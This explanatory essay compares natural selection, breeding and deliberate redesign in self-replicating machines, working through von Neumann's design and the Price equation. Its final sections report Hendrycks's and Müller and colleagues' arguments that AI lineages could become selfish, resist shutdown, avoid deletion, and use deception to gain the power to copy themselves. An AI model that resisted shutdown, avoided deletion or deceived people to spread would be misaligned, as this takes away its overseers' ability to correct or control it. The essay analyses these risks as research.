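# Would self-replicating machines evolve by natural selection or be redesigned on purpose?

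## What self-replication, selection and redesign are

A self-replicating machine can make another machine like itself, which can then do the same. Simple self-copying systems have run on computers since the 1950s. Physical machines that would gather raw materials and turn them into a working duplicate are still mostly concepts and prototypes, according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the idea.

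Suppose such a machine makes a copy, the copy makes another, and so on, until the thousandth machine has a stronger arm than the first. Occasional copying errors may have made some arms stronger, and machines with stronger arms may have left more copies than the others. Or perhaps the owners inspected every batch and let only the strongest machines go on copying. Or perhaps an engineer, or one of the machines, worked out that a stronger arm would dig more ore and added one to the plans.

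If copying errors and unequal copying produced the change, the process is natural selection, in which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others, with nobody choosing which. If the owners chose, it is breeding, as with dogs and wheat. If someone predicted what the new arm would do and picked it for that reason, it is deliberate redesign, called self-design when a machine plans changes to itself or plans its successor. A lineage is what changes in each case, and it consists of a replicator and all its descendants. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself or causes something else to make them. This definition is loose because nothing copies itself unaided; a program needs a processor, for example, and a robot needs ore. Taylor and Dorin make the same point about self-reproduction in general, which they say takes a suitable structure and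 a suitable environment.

### Butler and Marshall

The question is about as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out in 1859. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He thought "subservience to the use of man" had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals and plants, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. He also noticed that machines were already helping to make machines. He expected machines to gain supremacy over people in time, and called for every machine to be destroyed.

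Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, imagined machines evolving without a human choosing among them. In a talk at Cambridge around 1867, which Taylor and Dorin describe in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he proposed a machine that makes others like itself. Its descendants vary a little by accident, and those that suit their surroundings find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection is fully at work. The talk wasn't published until 1994, so hardly anyone knew of it.

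### Von Neumann's design

Neither man explained how a machine could contain everything needed to make another as complicated as itself. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed that problem in a September 1948 talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann started from the observation that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods their descendants have grown more complicated. Yet a machine tool seems to be more complicated than anything it makes, since it must hold the plan of the product and the means to carry out the plan. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

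His answer was a machine floating among loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, pieces that contract like muscles, and others that weld or cut. The machine had three working units and a description.

- The constructor, A, follows a description of any machine X and builds X out of the loose parts. The description is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape, and A uses it up as it goes.
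- The copier, B, turns one such chain into two identical chains.
- The controller, C, switches on B and then A, ties the finished X to the remaining chain, and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three units can reproduce. But furnish the assembly A + B + C with a description of A + B + C, and it will build a second A + B + C and send it off with a description of its own. (Burks points out in a note that the parent has then given away its only chain. If B makes three copies instead of two, both machines can carry on.)

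Von Neumann used the chain in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. Because B copies the chain directly, the chain doesn't have to include a plan of itself, which would need to include a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

In a later manuscript in the same volume, von Neumann gave a reason for using a description instead of copying the machine directly. A copier has to probe each part to learn its state. In a working machine, the probe may set off other parts and so change the original, whereas a description stays the same while it is read.

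The separate description also determines what offspring inherit. They inherit changes to the description but not changes to the machine, as Luis Rocha states in his 2025 lecture notes, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. A machine can have a further unit, D, which does some other job and is included in the description. If a random change alters the part of the description that covers D, the next machine has a modified unit, D′, and so do its descendants, because they all receive the altered description. If the change alters the part that covers A, B or C, the next generation is sterile. A bent arm on the parent is not inherited, because the description still specifies a straight one.

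Von Neumann had accidents in mind, but the rule also holds for deliberate changes. An engineer who edits the chain changes every robot that descends from it, while one who fits a better arm to a robot improves only that robot. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, quote the physicist Freeman Dyson making a related point about organisms, that evolution only needs to modify and extend the instructions and need not rebuild the basic biochemical machinery.

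All this was only an argument that such a machine is possible. The one version von Neumann worked out in detail exists on an infinite grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states. One machine with its tape fills about 200,000 cells. Taylor and Dorin date the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, to 1995.

### Faithful copiers and evolvable ones

Von Neumann required that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo heritable mutations. This excluded growing crystals, which make more of the same crystal but aren't considered self-reproducing machines. Taylor and Dorin prefer to treat self-reproduction and the ability to evolve separately. They call a machine that builds faithful copies of itself a "standard-replicator", and one that can also evolve through natural selection of heritable variations an "evo-replicator". Their third category, "maker-replicators",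 manufacture other goods besides copies of themselves, and their designers mostly regard evolution as a danger to prevent. Von Neumann intended his machine both to evolve and to manufacture other goods.

These labels describe what designers intend, and a machine may turn out differently. A robot built as a standard-replicator becomes an evo-replicator once its copier makes an error that the offspring survive and pass on. How often that would happen depends on the engineering.

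Natural selection acts only when something varies, something is inherited, and the variants proliferate or survive at different rates, according to Nettle (2020) in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. If all the robots have the same arm, there is nothing to select. If strong-armed robots have offspring whose arms are no stronger than average, the offspring don't inherit the advantage. If robots with strong and weak arms leave equal numbers of copies, the mix may change by chance but not in any consistent direction. A replicator's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, or is expected to leave, in the next generation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarizes three properties that Richard Dawkins said help a replicator, which are how many copies it makes, how accurate they are, and how long it lasts.

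### The Price equation

Selection and redesign can act on the same population at once, so it helps to have a way of telling how much each contributed. George Price, a chemist and journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, supplied one. In the form that Gardner (2020) uses in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is a parent's value for some trait, such as the strength of its arm, and z̄ is the average of z over all parents.
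- Δz̄ is the average of the trait among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
- w is a parent's relative fitness, that is, the number of its offspring divided by the average number per parent. The average of w is therefore 1.
- Δz is the average trait value of a parent's own offspring minus the parent's value.
- E is the average over all parents, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, E(wz) − E(w)E(z). It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring.

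A parent with fitness w contributes offspring whose average trait is z + Δz, so the average over all offspring is E(w(z + Δz)), or E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), gives the change in the average trait. Because E(w) = 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z, so the change is Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz), which is the right-hand side of the equation.

Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. Transmission covers every difference between parents and their offspring, whether error, learning or design caused it. He also rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. If either is zero, so is selection. This matches two of the three conditions above, that the trait must vary and that the variation must go along with fitness.

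Suppose half of a population of machines is type A and half is type B. Each A makes two copies of itself, each B makes one, and the parents then leave the population. Let z be 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so that z̄ is A's share of the population.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parents | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Trait value, z | 1 | 0 |
| Copies left | 2 | 1 |
| Relative fitness, w | 4/3 | 2/3 |
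| Δz with faithful copying | 0 | 0 |
| Δz if every A redesigns its offspring into B | −1 | 0 |

The average parent leaves 1.5 copies, so A's relative fitness is 4/3. E(wz) is 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3, and the selection term is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. With faithful copying the transmission term is zero, so A's share rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, since two of every three are As.

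Suppose instead that every A redesigns its offspring into Bs. The As still leave twice as many offspring, so the selection term is still 1/6. But the transmission term is now 1/2 × 4/3 × (−1) = −2/3. The sum is −1/2, so A's share falls from 1/2 to 0 in one generation, even though A is the fitter type. If the As turn only a quarter of their offspring into Bs, the transmission term is −1/6, which cancels the selection term, and A's share stays at 1/2.

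Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term. Nettle explains that DNA is copied faithfully and mutations are random with respect to function, so the average difference between parents and offspring is close to zero, and a steady trend over generations points to selection. In human culture, a steady trend can also come from errors in learning. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five of the previous generation. In one scenario, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and songs became simpler through selection. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became simpler without selection. In the third, they preferred teachers with the most intricate songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average song style look almost identical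 in all three scenarios.

Likewise, the thousandth machine's stronger arm is evidence of natural selection only if we also know which machines left more copies and how each copy differed from its parent.

The equation is an identity that holds for any population, so it cannot predict the next generation. Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that someone learning the game does need to know this. The split between selection and transmission also depends on how the two terms are defined. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* puts the offspring's trait, z′, into the covariance and writes the change as Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z). When every A redesigns its offspring into Bs, all the offspring have z′ = 0, and this version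 gives 0 for selection and −1/2 for transmission, the same total as Gardner's. Gardner's version suits the present question better because its selection term still shows the advantage that the As had and gave up by redesigning their offspring.

### Where variants come from and which ones spread

Where the stronger arm came from and what made strong arms common are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. The arm could have come from a copying error, the mixing of two parents' designs (which biologists call recombination), or somebody's drawing. The botanist Asa Gray confused the two questions as early as 1860, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin reprint. He compared evolution to the history of boats, treating the owners' alterations as variation and the survival of the best sorts as natural selection. But the owners in his story both think up the alterations and pick the boats, so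 he was describing redesign followed by breeding.

The answers can combine in other ways. An engineer might design five models of mining robot, send them to an asteroid and leave them to multiply. If one model has crowded out the rest a century later, the variants were designed, but natural selection determined which one survived. A breeder does the reverse, waiting for variants to arise by accident and keeping the good ones.

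The selection term in the Price equation is 1/6 whether type A arose from a copying error or was designed on purpose, and whether the As left more copies because they dug more ore or because their owner liked their colour. A forecast that machines will design their successors is therefore only about where new designs come from. It is not enough to predict which designs will become numerous, unless all the designers happen to agree, as the As did when they turned their offspring into Bs, or somebody controls how many copies of each design there are.

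## How sexual reproduction, copying and redesign produce new variants

Von Neumann's machine inherits a copy of its single parent's description. Most animals and plants inherit a mixture of genes from two parents, so nearly every individual is a new combination. An engineer can decide what the next generation will be like before building it.

### Sexual reproduction

A human cell holds two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. When the body makes an egg or a sperm cell, matching chromosomes swap stretches of DNA, and the new cell receives one copy of each gene at random, almost independently for genes that lie far apart. Egg and sperm then fuse into a cell with two copies again. Mutation creates new versions of genes, while recombination only combines existing versions in new ways and doesn't by itself make any version more common.

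Sexual reproduction has disadvantages compared with cloning, mainly because sons don't bear young. Suppose every female can raise two offspring. A sexual female has one son and one daughter on average, so the number of sexual females stays the same. A female that clones herself has two daughters, four granddaughters and so on. If one female among 1,000 starts cloning herself, her line has 1,024 females after ten generations and outnumbers the 999 sexual ones. Biologists call this the twofold cost of sex. It applies in full only where fathers contribute nothing but genes, and it disappears if a father's help lets a couple raise twice as many young. Finding a mate also takes time, and recombination breaks up a combination of genes that worked well enough for the parent to survive and breed.

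Roze (2012), in *Disentangling the Benefits of Sex*, calls the prevalence of sex puzzling given such costs, since complete asexuality is rare among eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. August Weismann proposed the oldest explanation in 1889, and Thomas Hunt Morgan, Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller developed it in the following decades. If two individuals acquire different useful mutations and reproduce asexually, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations will probably disappear along with its line. If the two can mate, some of their offspring will have both mutations. Roze describes experiments with rotifers, microscopic water animals that can reproduce with or without sex. Populations that had to adapt to a new environment evolved higher rates of sex, because mixing genes quickly produced well-adapted combinations.

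Sex also helps to remove harmful mutations. A clone has all the harmful mutations of its parent plus any new ones, except in the rare case where a mutation exactly reverses an earlier one. If the few individuals with the fewest mutations all happen to die childless, the smallest number in the population goes up by one and doesn't come down again. This is Muller's ratchet. In the standard model, the number of individuals free of harmful mutations settles at about

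n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s is the fraction by which each one lowers fitness. With N = 10,000, U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the average individual has five harmful mutations and about 67 individuals have none. With N = 1,000 only about seven have none, and a run of bad luck can easily eliminate them. Two sexual parents with different harmful mutations can have offspring with neither, so for them the loss is reversible.

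The explanation based on useful mutations is incomplete, because recombination breaks up good combinations as readily as it makes them. Adi Livnat's *Interaction-based evolution* (2013) points out that specialists have long known that producing a huge number of combinations doesn't explain sex on its own. In 2008, Livnat, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed that because sex constantly changes which genes occur together, it favors versions of genes that do well in many combinations, even if other versions do better in one particular combination. They called this property mixability.

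For example, suppose gene A comes in two versions and gene B in three, and all six combinations are equally common. A1 gives a fitness of 1.3 with B1 but only 0.6 with B2 or B3. A2 gives 1.0 with B1 and 1.2 with B2 or B3. Among clones, the line with A1 and B1 has the highest fitness and crowds out the others. In a sexual population, reproduction keeps separating that pair, so the success of each version of A depends on its average fitness across all versions of B. That average is about 0.83 for A1 and 1.13 for A2, so A2 spreads. As A1 becomes rare, B1 declines too, because it gives a lower fitness with A2 than B2 or B3 does. The population ends up with A2 and a mixture of B2 and B3, at a fitness of 1.2.

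The clones are fitter, at 1.3. But if a new version of B appears, A2 is more likely to work well with it than A1, which has done well with only one partner. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (2020) reports the same for larger numbers of genes, in organisms with one copy of each gene and in organisms with two. The versions that performed better across existing combinations were also the most likely to perform better across the much larger number of combinations that had never occurred. The paper concludes that average fitness, the usual measure of the benefits of sex, is not enough to explain sex.

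### Copying

A copy inherits its parent's combination of traits intact, and the parent needs no mate. But a line of copies can change only through its own copying errors, so useful changes have to arise in that line one after another.

In a population of 1,000 machines that each make one copy per generation and then wear out, a particular useful change that occurs in one copy in a million appears about once in 1,000 generations. If a line needs five such changes, in any order, the first takes about 200 generations to appear, and the next four take about 250, 333, 500 and 1,000. The total of about 2,300 generations is optimistic because it assumes that each improved machine's descendants take over immediately. In practice, most new variants, even good ones, die out by chance while they are still rare.

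A larger population helps less than one might expect. Among a hundred million machines, each change appears about a hundred times per generation, but different changes mostly appear in separate lines. These lines then compete, and the winning line lacks the changes that arose in the others.

### Redesign

A designer starts with a working machine and an idea about what would improve it. The simplest procedure is to replace only one part, run the machine, and put the old part back if the new one is worse. An organism can't undo a harmful mutation this way, so its line dies out or becomes less common unless recombination or a chance reverse mutation removes the damage.

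A new design can be tested without building the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged ways of trying things out as the floors of a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) summarizes the ground floor as Darwinian evolution, where each organism is itself the trial and failure means leaving fewer offspring. On the next floor, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, an animal tries out behaviours during its life and repeats those that bring rewards. Above that he put creatures that first try out an action in their heads, so a bad idea wastes only the time they spent on it. Deliberate redesign belongs on this floor, except that the trial takes place in a drawing or simulation instead of a head.

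A designer can also take parts from unrelated machines. The builder of a digging robot could use the battery of a delivery drone, provided it fits. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes from quite different bacteria, often on small rings of DNA, whereas sexual organisms are mostly limited to mates of their own species. Antibiotic resistance can pass from one species to another this way. The recipient keeps the rest of its genome, so it gains the new part without giving up half of a working design.

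*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) discusses AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. In an article republished by the technology site Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes the paper's suggestion that a large language model might do something similar to bacterial gene transfer. The model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and add code that provides them. Bacteria take up DNA more or less indiscriminately, without predicting its usefulness, and natural selection then affects which of the resulting variants persist.

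Finally, a designer can write what a machine learned in use into the next version. Suppose a robot finds that it drops fewer rocks when it closes its gripper slowly. In von Neumann's scheme, its copies don't inherit that lesson, because it isn't in the description. If the robot can edit its description, every later copy will close its gripper slowly from the start. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the work of Müller and his colleagues, lists it among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms do.

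Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, finds an analogy in how companies train language models today. Words and phrases that people use often are common in the training text, so they become part of the model. He points out that a model can get such built-in knowledge from people or other AI systems, whereas an animal gets its instincts only from its ancestors.

Organisms have a slow route from learning to instinct, known as the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a trick survive better, mutations that make the trick easier to learn will spread, and after many generations the young may perform it without learning. A machine that edits its own description skips those generations, but it has to distinguish useful lessons from damage and outdated habits, such as a worn bearing or a habit of driving around a hole that somebody has since filled in.

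### An example with ten useful changes

Suppose one parent has five useful changes and the other has five more, all in different genes. Each parent has one copy of every gene, and the offspring is equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent, independently of the other genes. Its chance of getting all ten useful changes is therefore (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. On average, offspring get five, the same number as each parent has.

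A breeder could get all ten changes without waiting for that one offspring in 1,024. About one in 18 offspring has at least eight of the changes. If two offspring have eight each and are missing different ones, one in 16 of their offspring has all ten, so a hundred or so offspring over two generations will often be enough. But if a machine with all ten mates with one that has five, only one in 32 of their offspring gets the complete set. To keep the set together, the breeder has to pair complete machines with each other or switch to copying.

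Two lines of clones can't combine their changes, so whichever line wins must still acquire the other line's five changes itself. With the numbers used above for copying, that takes about 2,300 generations.

A designer can put all ten changes into one machine straight away, but they may not work together. Ten changes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and any pair might clash. The five changes within each parent have already worked together, which covers 10 pairs per parent, or 20 in all, and leaves 25 pairs untested. If each untested pair has an independent 2 per cent chance of clashing, the probability that the machine has no clashes is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. If the changes came from ten unrelated machines, all 45 pairs would be untested and the probability would be about 40 per cent. Some clashes might also appear only when three particular changes are combined, and ten changes form 120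 groups of three.

A sexually produced offspring that inherits all ten changes runs the same risk, because it has the same 45 pairs of changes that could clash. If two do clash, the offspring is lost, whereas a designer who tests before copying loses only a prototype.

### Crossing gaps

So far every change has been useful on its own, but often a change helps only in combination with another. Suppose a robot would dig faster with a stronger motor and a bigger battery. The stronger motor alone drains the present battery too soon, and the bigger battery alone adds weight without any benefit. Let the present design have a fitness of 1, a machine with either change alone 0.95, and a machine with both 1.2.

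In a population of a million copying machines, where each change turns up in one copy in a million, a change that is good on its own appears about once per generation. The stronger motor appears just as often, but each line that has it shrinks by 5 per cent per generation, so only about 20 machines have it at any time. Another 20 or so have only the bigger battery. To produce the good combination, one of these 40 machines must make a copy with the other change. The chance of this is 40 in a million per generation, so the average wait is 25,000 generations. If three changes help only when all are present, and machines with two of them have a fitness of 0.9, the wait is over 800 million generations.

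Natural selection stalls because a machine's present design determines how many copies it leaves now. Being halfway to a better design doesn't add any.

Sex can make this worse. A machine with both changes that mates with an ordinary one passes both on to only a quarter of their offspring. In a population of constant size, each individual is a parent of two offspring on average, so a machine with a fitness of 1.2 would have an average of 1.2 × 2 × 1/4 = 0.6 offspring with both changes. It would need an average of at least one to keep the combination from becoming rarer.

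It is uncertain how often real lineages get stuck like this. A species with thousands of genes has a great many single changes available, and it gets stuck only if all of them are harmful or useless. Michael Desai, in his contribution to *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* (2026), suggests that the huge number of dimensions may produce regularities that help evolution, and that past evolution may have brought organisms to places from which further adaptation is easy. Small populations also sometimes cross a gap when a slightly harmful change spreads by chance.

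An engineer who understands motors and batteries can fit both at once, without building the two inferior machines in between. A designer can also prepare for conditions that no earlier machine has met, for example by fitting heaters before sending the robots somewhere cold. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the conventional view that natural selection can't produce adaptations to an environment the population hasn't yet encountered.

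Watson and colleagues think the conventional view needs revising because an organism's development affects which variants its mutations produce, and development itself evolves. They argue that natural selection changes the relationships between genes in much the same way that learning changes the connections in a neural network. A trained network can often handle examples it has never seen. Past selection might similarly make a population better at producing useful variants later, but only if the new conditions have something in common with the old ones. Adding the heaters doesn't depend on that similarity, but it does require somebody to know that the place is cold.

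### Where foresight fails

A new design may not perform as predicted, as when a battery that did well in the workshop fails after a year of dust. A copying error that caused the same fault would affect one machine and its descendants, but a design decision can put the fault into every new machine at once. Restoring the old part then requires someone to notice the fault in time and to have kept the old design.

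Predictions are most often wrong because parts interact, and living cells contain many such interactions. According to *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* (2025), complex traits typically don't come from changes in single genes, because gene products work together in networks, where one gene can affect several traits and its effect can depend on other genes. The review therefore proposes evolution as an alternative to engineering synthetic cells from first principles. Researchers would combine working modules, generate many genetic variants of the combination, test how they perform, and repeat.

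Designers also miss good solutions because they consider only the designs their understanding suggests. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit needed some parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the rest, and an engineer would not have designed it that way.

*Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* found a similar limit in computer simulations of culture. Simulated individuals chose an option for each step of a task, and the hard tasks required very precise combinations. Populations could achieve the best performance by recombination alone, in which newcomers copied from several predecessors and favoured the successful ones. The study's explanation resembles the one for sex. This copying filtered out options that combined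 badly with the other common ones, so almost any mixture of the remaining options would do reasonably well. Design by individual thought has no such filter unless somebody tests the results.

Much practical work lies between blind variation and design. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies and selects candidate solutions, keeps little information about solutions it has discarded. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* (2026) describes a method that trains a generative model on solutions from earlier generations and uses it to propose new ones. The proposals are better than random because they draw on earlier solutions, but no one has worked out in advance what each will do.

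| | Sexual reproduction | Copying | Deliberate redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variants come from | Mutation, then mixing of two parents' genes | Copying errors | A plan based on a prediction |
| Ten useful changes, five in each parent | 1 offspring in 1,024 has all ten | About 2,300 generations in the example | One new version, with 25 untested pairs |
| Harmful changes | Some offspring have fewer than either parent | Can build up through Muller's ratchet | The designer can put the old part back |
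| Two changes that help only together | Mixing tends to separate them | A very long wait | One step, if the prediction is right |
| Traits acquired in use | Lost | Lost, unless the copy includes them | Can go into the next version |
| Parts from unrelated lineages | Very rarely | Sometimes, as in bacteria | Yes, if they fit |
| Main costs | Sons, finding a mate, broken combinations | Waiting, and lines that cannot pool their changes | Design, testing, and mistakes that reach every copy |

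### What a self-copying machine lacks

Some of these differences come from features that a sexual organism has and a machine may not. Estep's 2024 paper in the journal AI & Society, *Multiple unnatural attributes of AI undermine common anthropomorphically biased takeover speculations*, lists eight "unnatural attributes" of digital AI. His 2026 article cites that paper and names five human features that present AI systems lack: inherent mortality, a split between the body and the genes it carries, confinement to one individual, a drive to reproduce, and the need to compete for a mate. The drive to reproduce has more to do with machines' goals than with how variants arise, but the other four directly affect how a lineage can change.

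- A machine that copies itself needs no mate. It avoids the twofold cost, and it also misses the automatic mixing that brings useful changes together, unless a designer does the mixing.
- It has no fixed lifespan. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* mentions the technical immortality of an artificial mind, its copy-paste reproduction, and the possibility of switching it off and on again. A machine that lasts can change without having offspring, because its owner can refit it. Long lives also slow selection down. In the earlier example with types A and B, A's share rose from 1/2 to 2/3 because the parents left the population. If they had stayed, it would have risen only to 3/5.
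- Nothing separates its body from its germ line. In most animals the cells that become eggs and sperm are set apart from the rest of the body, so what happens to a muscle has no effect on the genes in an egg. A program can copy the same files that it runs and modifies. A robot of von Neumann's type does have a separate description, but an arm that can build a robot can probably also edit a tape.
- It need not have a single body. A thousand robots can run the same control program, and one correction to the master copy can change them all overnight, without any of them reproducing. It is then hard to say whether there are a thousand replicators or one, and any calculation of fitness depends on the answer.

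A designer could give machines any of these features. Programmers have written evolutionary algorithms with two-parent recombination for decades, and a timer that permanently shuts a robot down would give it a fixed lifespan. Organisms inherit sex and death from their ancestors, but in machines both would be design decisions that a later designer could reverse.

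## The view that natural selection will govern artificial lineages

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that companies will have less and less freedom to give their machines a fixed lifespan, forbid them to copy themselves or remove unwanted traits. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build safe ones.

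### Hendrycks's argument

He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are nearly the same as Nettle's: variation, inheritance and unequal spread.

Hendrycks expects variation because banks, armies and households want different things from AI and will each adapt a general model to their own purposes. Varied systems also make better decisions as a group, and a single fault is less likely to disable them all. He contrasts this with a scenario he considers highly improbable, in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another. OpenMind's researchers would then decide what nearly every advanced AI is like, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

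He calls inheritance "retention" and considers it easy to satisfy because a system doesn't have to copy itself. Developers may modify the previous version, train the new one to imitate it, or start from scratch and reuse only the architecture and training data. In each case the new version resembles the old one to some degree. This requirement is much looser than von Neumann's scheme, in which the offspring receives an exact copy of the description.

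Useful systems spread because people adopt them, but so do systems that only seem useful, for example because they tell users what they already believe. Systems that are hard to switch off also last longer. An assistant that runs the payroll is more likely to be there in ten years than one that staff can remove in a minute.

Most of the selection comes from competition between firms and between states. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that insists on checking them, so companies drop the checks to be more efficient. Hendrycks compares an AI told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second will rarely need to break the law, but it has the option when doing so gives it an advantage. A scrupulous developer can't prevent this alone, because the systems of less scrupulous developers will spread instead.

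He thinks that competition has already had this effect. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games, but its reasoning was no longer written in rules that people could read. Large language models went further, and their developers discovered some of their abilities only after release.

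Finally, he argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. A human generation takes decades, whereas AI systems that develop their own successors might go through many generations in minutes. The original designers' intentions would soon have little influence on the result.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. This definition concerns what becomes common, not motives. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out to a gene for killing other males' cubs, although no lion intends to spread its genes. Likewise, an AI behaves selfishly in this sense if it takes over somebody's job, even if it has no idea what a person is, or if it says "ouch" in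 a way that makes people reluctant to delete it.

Because the definition concerns information, selfish behavior doesn't always benefit the individual machine. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense, because the queen and the other workers carry much of the same genetic information. Hendrycks also describes AI systems that help one another but not people as selfish. He points out that seeking power or avoiding shutdown can lower fitness. A machine that hoards all its resources may lose to one that uses them to produce offspring, and offspring that differ slightly are safer than exact copies because one weakness can't destroy them all.

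Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is so broad that a selfish system need not be harmful. A diagnostic program that hospitals adopt because it saves lives would qualify, since its information spreads and the phrase "often at the expense of others" doesn't exclude cases where everyone benefits. Selection almost by definition favours traits that help their carriers spread. The danger comes from traits that spread by harming people, and Hendrycks needs a separate reason to expect those.

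He thinks the ways that cooperation evolves among animals would not protect people from AI. Vampire bats share blood with group members who went hungry, but trading favours is only worthwhile while each side has something to offer, and people may eventually have nothing that AI systems need. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AI systems. Groups whose members help each other can beat less cooperative groups, but a group of AI systems would do better without people once people contribute nothing.

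All three reasons apply mainly to a future in which AI is far more capable than people and no longer depends on them. As long as customers pay for the computers and decide what runs on them, an assistant that visibly harms its customers will lose them. Assistants that harm customers in ways they can't see, or that harm other people, could spread well before that future arrives.

### Breeders and ecosystems

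Hendrycks says little about how selection under human control differs from selection without it. That difference is central to *Evolvable AI*, which Müller and colleagues published in PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may soon emerge from current trends.

In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. A laboratory might make a hundred variants of a programming assistant, test them all and copy the best three. In this report, that counts as breeding. Natural selection corresponds to the "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. Variants that get hold of computing power and escape deletion become common, whether or not anyone wants them to.

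The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the warning exaggerates how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use that influence to acquire the ability to copy itself with heritable variation.

A system needs replication, heredity, variation and selection to become evolvable. Replication is easy for software, but it is less obvious what would play the part of genes. According to Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Müller and colleagues propose three candidates:

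- adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that adjust a large model to a particular task;
- fine-tunes, which are models that have had further training;
- merges, which combine the numbers of several trained models and so resemble recombination.

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They would check five properties of any AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with some independence. The first three are whether the agent can start new copies, whether its instructions, memories or tools persist in later copies, and whether it can alter them. The other two are whether something, such as sales or success in avoiding detection, makes some versions more common, and whether the agent has access to cloud computers, robots or other outside resources.

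A customer-service agent that can rewrite its own instructions forms a lineage if it can save the new instructions and start further copies from them. No lineage forms if the company deletes every copy at midnight and starts again from the same file, because the changes are lost. Once there is a lineage, selection begins as soon as the changes affect how many copies each version starts. This doesn't require much intelligence. In a passage from *Evolvable AI* that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues suggest that the complexity needed for open-ended evolution may be a more important threshold than artificial general intelligence. They think biology gives reason to believe that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it surpasses human thinking.

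Müller and colleagues recognize that machines could change in ways organisms can't. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says that evolvable AI could improve its function by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Müller and colleagues count this, like inherited learning, as a reason to expect faster evolution. However a variant arises, it still has to compete for computers, money and users, as the designed mining robots competed on their asteroid. When the variants are better, selection has more useful variation to act on in each generation.

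### A new major transition

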